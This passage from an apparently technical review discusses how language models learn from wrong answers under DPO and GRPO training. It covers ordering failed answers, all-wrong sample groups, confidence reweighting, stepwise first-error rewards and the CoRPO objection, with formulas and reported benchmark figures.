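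On routes, GPT-4o's orderings at M10 did much better than the proxy's, although the proxy's are right by definition. This may be because M10 selects pairs that GPT-4o considers far apart, while the proxy-ordered pairs seem to include many small differences. But larger differences aren't always better. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) points out that DPO learns little from a pair once the model separates it easily. The strength of the update is proportional to $\sigma(-u)$, which falls from 0.5 when $u$ is 0 to 0.02 when $u$ is 4. This doesn't seem to have hurt Yao and colleagues' M10 runs, which on average made the model less wrong and more often correct than the M50 runs did.

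GPT-4o's verdicts may also contain useful information that the proxy lacks. Yao and colleagues tested the route-trained models on maximum-flow problems, which weren't in the training data. The average proxy score of the wrong answers rose from 0.112 to between 0.326 and 0.348 after training on GPT-4o's orderings, but only to 0.151 and 0.202 after training on the proxy's. GPT-4o read the written reasoning, so its orderings may reflect better methods as well as shorter routes. If so, preference accuracy doesn't measure everything that makes an ordering useful for training. The share of correct answers rose only slightly, from 6.9% to an average of 8.7% with GPT-4o's orderings.

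None of Yao and colleagues' reported runs used randomly ordered pairs, a control that would show how much of the gain comes from the ordering. If random pairs produced similar gains, the cause would have to be something else, such as practice with the answer format, a general drop in the probability of wrong answers, or the search over 81 combinations of training settings.

The COM2 runs are a rough substitute, because GPT-4o's orderings of Llama's answers agreed with the proxy only 53% to 54% of the time. Training on these nearly random orderings raised the average proxy score of wrong answers by 0.024, compared with 0.018 for the proxy's own ordering. Part of the gain may therefore not depend on the ordering, though GPT-4o may have been right in some cases where the proxy was wrong.

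Geng and colleagues ran controls of this kind. In one experiment, they used a small Llama model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Training it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised that number to 81.1. Reversing the pairs reduced it to 1.1, and using pairs in which both answers had three headings left it at 6.1, so the order clearly mattered for this simple feature. In a more realistic test, training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a smaller model raised its benchmark average from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it on the reversed pairs lowered the average from 63.9 to 63.2.

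A model can also learn from wrong answers that nobody has ordered. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained one copy of Mistral 7B on correct answers to school science questions and another on wrong answers. They scored each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second. Accuracy was 66.3% with the first copy alone and 81.2% with both. Training the second copy on unrelated text, such as "is playing the piano" as the answer to a chemistry question, still raised accuracy to about 70%, but plausible wrong answers worked best. The method differs from DPO because it can only choose among supplied options, but the results suggest one reason why Yao and colleagues' gains are barely related to the accuracy of the orderings.

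### When every sampled answer is wrong

DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model instead answers questions during training, and a program rewards each answer, usually with 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ answers to each question and compares every reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

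Training makes answers with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If one of eight answers is correct, the average reward is 0.125, so the correct answer's reward is 0.875 above average and each wrong answer's is 0.125 below. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question.

On hard questions, a model's sampled answers are often all wrong. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that if a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, all $G$ answers are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. At $p = 0.05$, this is 66% for eight answers and 44% for sixteen. In *Don't Waste Mistakes*, Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics with 16 answers per question. Nearly 45% of the groups of answers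 were entirely wrong early in training, and about 35% still were at the end.

The failures in such a group can be quite different. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed attempts at one programming problem, all of which get an advantage of 0 under GRPO. Four reached the length limit without ever running any code, and a fifth reached it after a single failed call. The other three ran code repeatedly and settled on a flawed algorithm.

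A common response, according to *EP-GRPO* (2026), is to discard these groups and sample others, but this removes the hardest questions. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead gives the model part of a known solution to start from. A third option is to rank the wrong answers and reward them differently, which would produce different advantages.

### Penalising confident errors

Feng and colleagues give wrong answers different rewards according to the model's confidence in them. They measure confidence as $\bar\pi$, the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. In a group with no correct answer, the reward is

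$$\tilde r_i = -\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\bar\pi_i}{D - \bar\pi_i}, \qquad D = 2\max_j \bar\pi_j$$

If three wrong answers have confidences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, then $D$ is 1.6, and their rewards before the division by $G$ are −1, −0.6 and −0.33. The average is −0.64, so training makes the answer with the highest confidence less likely and the other two more likely. Groups with no correct answer get a quarter of the weight of other groups, because confidence is a weaker signal than correctness.

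Compared with ordinary GRPO, this method raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 54.1% to 56.6%. It raised Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy from 67.1% to 68.6%. The share of problems that Llama solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 72.7% to 75.3%. These figures are averages of two runs.

The logit-based method ranks the more probable of two wrong answers higher, while Feng and colleagues' confidence reweighting penalises it more. Both can be reasonable because they have different purposes. Suppose a model gives the route of length 8 a probability of 0.60, the route of length 11 a probability of 0.05, and the correct route a probability of 0.02. The logit-based method correctly ranks 8 above 11. Confidence reweighting penalises 8 more without assuming that 11 is closer to the truth. The model will keep producing 8, so lowering its probability frees far more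 probability for the correct route than lowering that of 11.

Whether anyone has checked the answers also matters. Feng and colleagues cite several methods that reward confidence when no checker is available, but once a checker has rejected every answer, a high probability is no longer a reason to think an answer correct. The two approaches still conflict as training signals, since one would raise 8 relative to 11 and the other would lower it. Yao and colleagues didn't train on probability-based orderings, so their results don't help decide between the two. If errors cluster near the truth, confidence reweighting may penalise near misses the most.

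### Credit for the steps before the first error

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, instead use a judge model to find the first error in each wrong solution. If a solution has five steps and the first error is in the fourth, its score $s$ is 3/5. The reward is

$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(s - \gamma)}}$$

With $\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, which seem to be the intended values, a score of 3/5 gives a reward of 0.73 and a score of 1/5 gives 0.05. A solution that fails late therefore gets a much higher reward than one that fails early.

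One of their experiments resembles Yao and colleagues' training, because it used only groups in which all six answers were wrong. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 64.2% to 69.5% on the AMC 2023 competition and from 17.1% to 20.4% on the harder AIME 2024, but fell from 83.6% to 83.0% on a sample of MATH. Training only on correct answers gave 66.9%, 18.8% and 83.6% respectively.

In full reinforcement learning, the method beat ordinary GRPO by 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points on average across nine tests, depending on the model and the judge, though it did worse on some tests. Chen and colleagues found that it works best when failed solutions are mostly sound, for example when the model ran out of space near the end. The method added at most about 2.5% to computing time, because it used the judge only for all-wrong groups in the first three of twelve passes through the data.

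The judge didn't need to be able to solve the problems, but it saw a reference solution. The method therefore helps with problems that are too hard for the model being trained, provided someone has already solved them.

Larger training projects have also used graded rewards for failure. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), which describes a model for operations research, tested three special treatments for groups that give no signal, one of which replaced a failed attempt with a stored correct one. It kept the standard group average and gave different kinds of failure different rewards.

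### The objection to rewarding the less bad failure

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, object that graded rewards can reinforce errors. In one of their examples, a model had to judge two solutions to a programming problem and gave the wrong one the higher rating. This mistaken judgement received a reward of −1, but the group's average was −1.125, so GRPO gave it an advantage of +0.125. In a typical batch from early in training, 18% of attempts were failures with a positive advantage.

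Their remedy is to compare each reward with a minimum standard for correctness whenever the group's average is below that standard. In the example, the standard is 0, so the advantage becomes −1. Models trained this way transferred better to a new subject but did slightly worse on the one they had practised:

| Training subject | Test subject | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
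| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

The objection applies to both remedies for all-wrong groups, since each gives some wrong answers a positive advantage. But CoRPO still penalizes a failure with a reward of −2 more than one with −1, so an accurate ordering of failures remains useful.

The change also matters less on average than the example suggests. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to a near miss with a reward of −1, 0.69 to a worse answer with a reward of −2, and 0.01 to the correct answer, with a reward of 1. The expected reward is −1.67. Subtracting the same fixed number from every reward doesn't change the average direction of the update, apart from the effects of normalisation and other practical adjustments. The near miss has a reward above −1.67, so over many groups it becomes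 more likely under either method. The methods differ more within a single group. GRPO shifts probability from the worse failures to the better ones, whereas CoRPO lowers the probability of every sampled failure, which leaves more for answers the model hasn't tried.

Both remedies also limit the risk. Chen and colleagues use graded rewards only when every answer in the group is wrong, and Feng and colleagues scale their penalties so that wrong answers keep a negative advantage whenever the group contains a correct one. Training therefore stops reinforcing near misses once the model starts to find the right answer. Garg and colleagues tested models that judge pairs of solutions, so their results don't show whether rewarding partly correct reasoning does harm before then.

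The objection is strongest when the wrong answers are ranked poorly. Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer three headings over two, and it began making almost every word a heading, so training can extend a preference far beyond the examples. If a judge prefers some wrong answers only because they look more polished, training may exaggerate that preference too.
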